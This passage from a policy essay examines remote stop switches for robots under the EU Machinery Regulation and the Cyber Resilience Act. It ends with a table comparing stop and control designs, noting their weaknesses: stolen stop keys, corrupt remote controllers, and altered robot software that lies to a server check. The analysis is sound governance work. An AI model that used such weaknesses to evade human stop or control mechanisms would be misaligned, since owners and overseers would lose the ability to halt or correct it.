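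This last rule makes some machines depend on a remote system, but for the supervisor's benefit. The regulation does not require a switch that can stop a machine against its owner's wishes. Besides police and military machines, it excludes road vehicles and many household appliances, and a manufacturer might argue that a home humanoid is a household appliance.

Part of the industry wanted more time. CECIMO warned in its *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) that companies might interpret some requirements differently because the requirements have to fit with other new laws. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026, but a Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms that the January date still stands. EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the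 AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more generally, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where automatic updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, but users must be able to postpone them or easily turn them off. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must keep security updates separate from those that change what the product does. An owner could then accept a security fix without accepting a new way for the manufacturer to disable the robot.

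NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that one part of the Act is already in force: since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours. If somebody stole a stop key and used it, the manufacturer would probably have to report it under this rule.

The act also requires products to protect commands and programs against changes that the user hasn't authorised. That is hard to reconcile with a switch that overrules the user, so a European law that made such switches compulsory would probably need an exception. Legislators could set the limits on size and duration in that exception.

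### The designs compared

These are rough judgements.

| Design | Effect on misuse | Effect on abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per order, with a weekly quota | Enough for ordinary crimes | Prevents a fleet-wide stop | Doesn't protect a small target, or stop a private army |
| Stops that expire | Gives police time to arrive | Limits the cost of each false stop | The criminal may still have the robot |
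| Public log and notice | Little | Makes secret use difficult | Misses hidden locks |
| Lease for every robot | Also stops disconnected robots | Lets the holder stop the fleet by doing nothing | Server failure or bankruptcy |
| Lease imposed by a court | Also stops known offenders' disconnected robots | Exposes few owners | Misses first offenders |
| Server check of the robot's rules | Detects simple alterations | Lets the server's operator dictate the rules | Altered software can lie |
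| Escrowed messages that end leases | Frees criminals' robots too | Protects owners after a bankruptcy | Somebody else must repair the software |
| Separate stop circuit | Can work when the main software is corrupt | A stolen stop key can't steer or reprogram robots | Updates can still immobilise the robot |
| Gradual, inspected updates | Little | Slows a harmful update | Slows urgent repairs |
| Overwatch by remote control | Can move a robot out of danger | Lets a corrupt controller use robots as weapons | Needs very trustworthy controllers |
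| Keep-away signals | Protect a person or place | Work only nearby | Burglars could repel guard robots |
| Built-in limits on places and tasks | Prevent some crimes without a connection | Need no decision in each case | Whoever controls updates can change them |
| Weaker motors | Reduce the harm a robot can do | Give the holder no power | Make the robot less useful |
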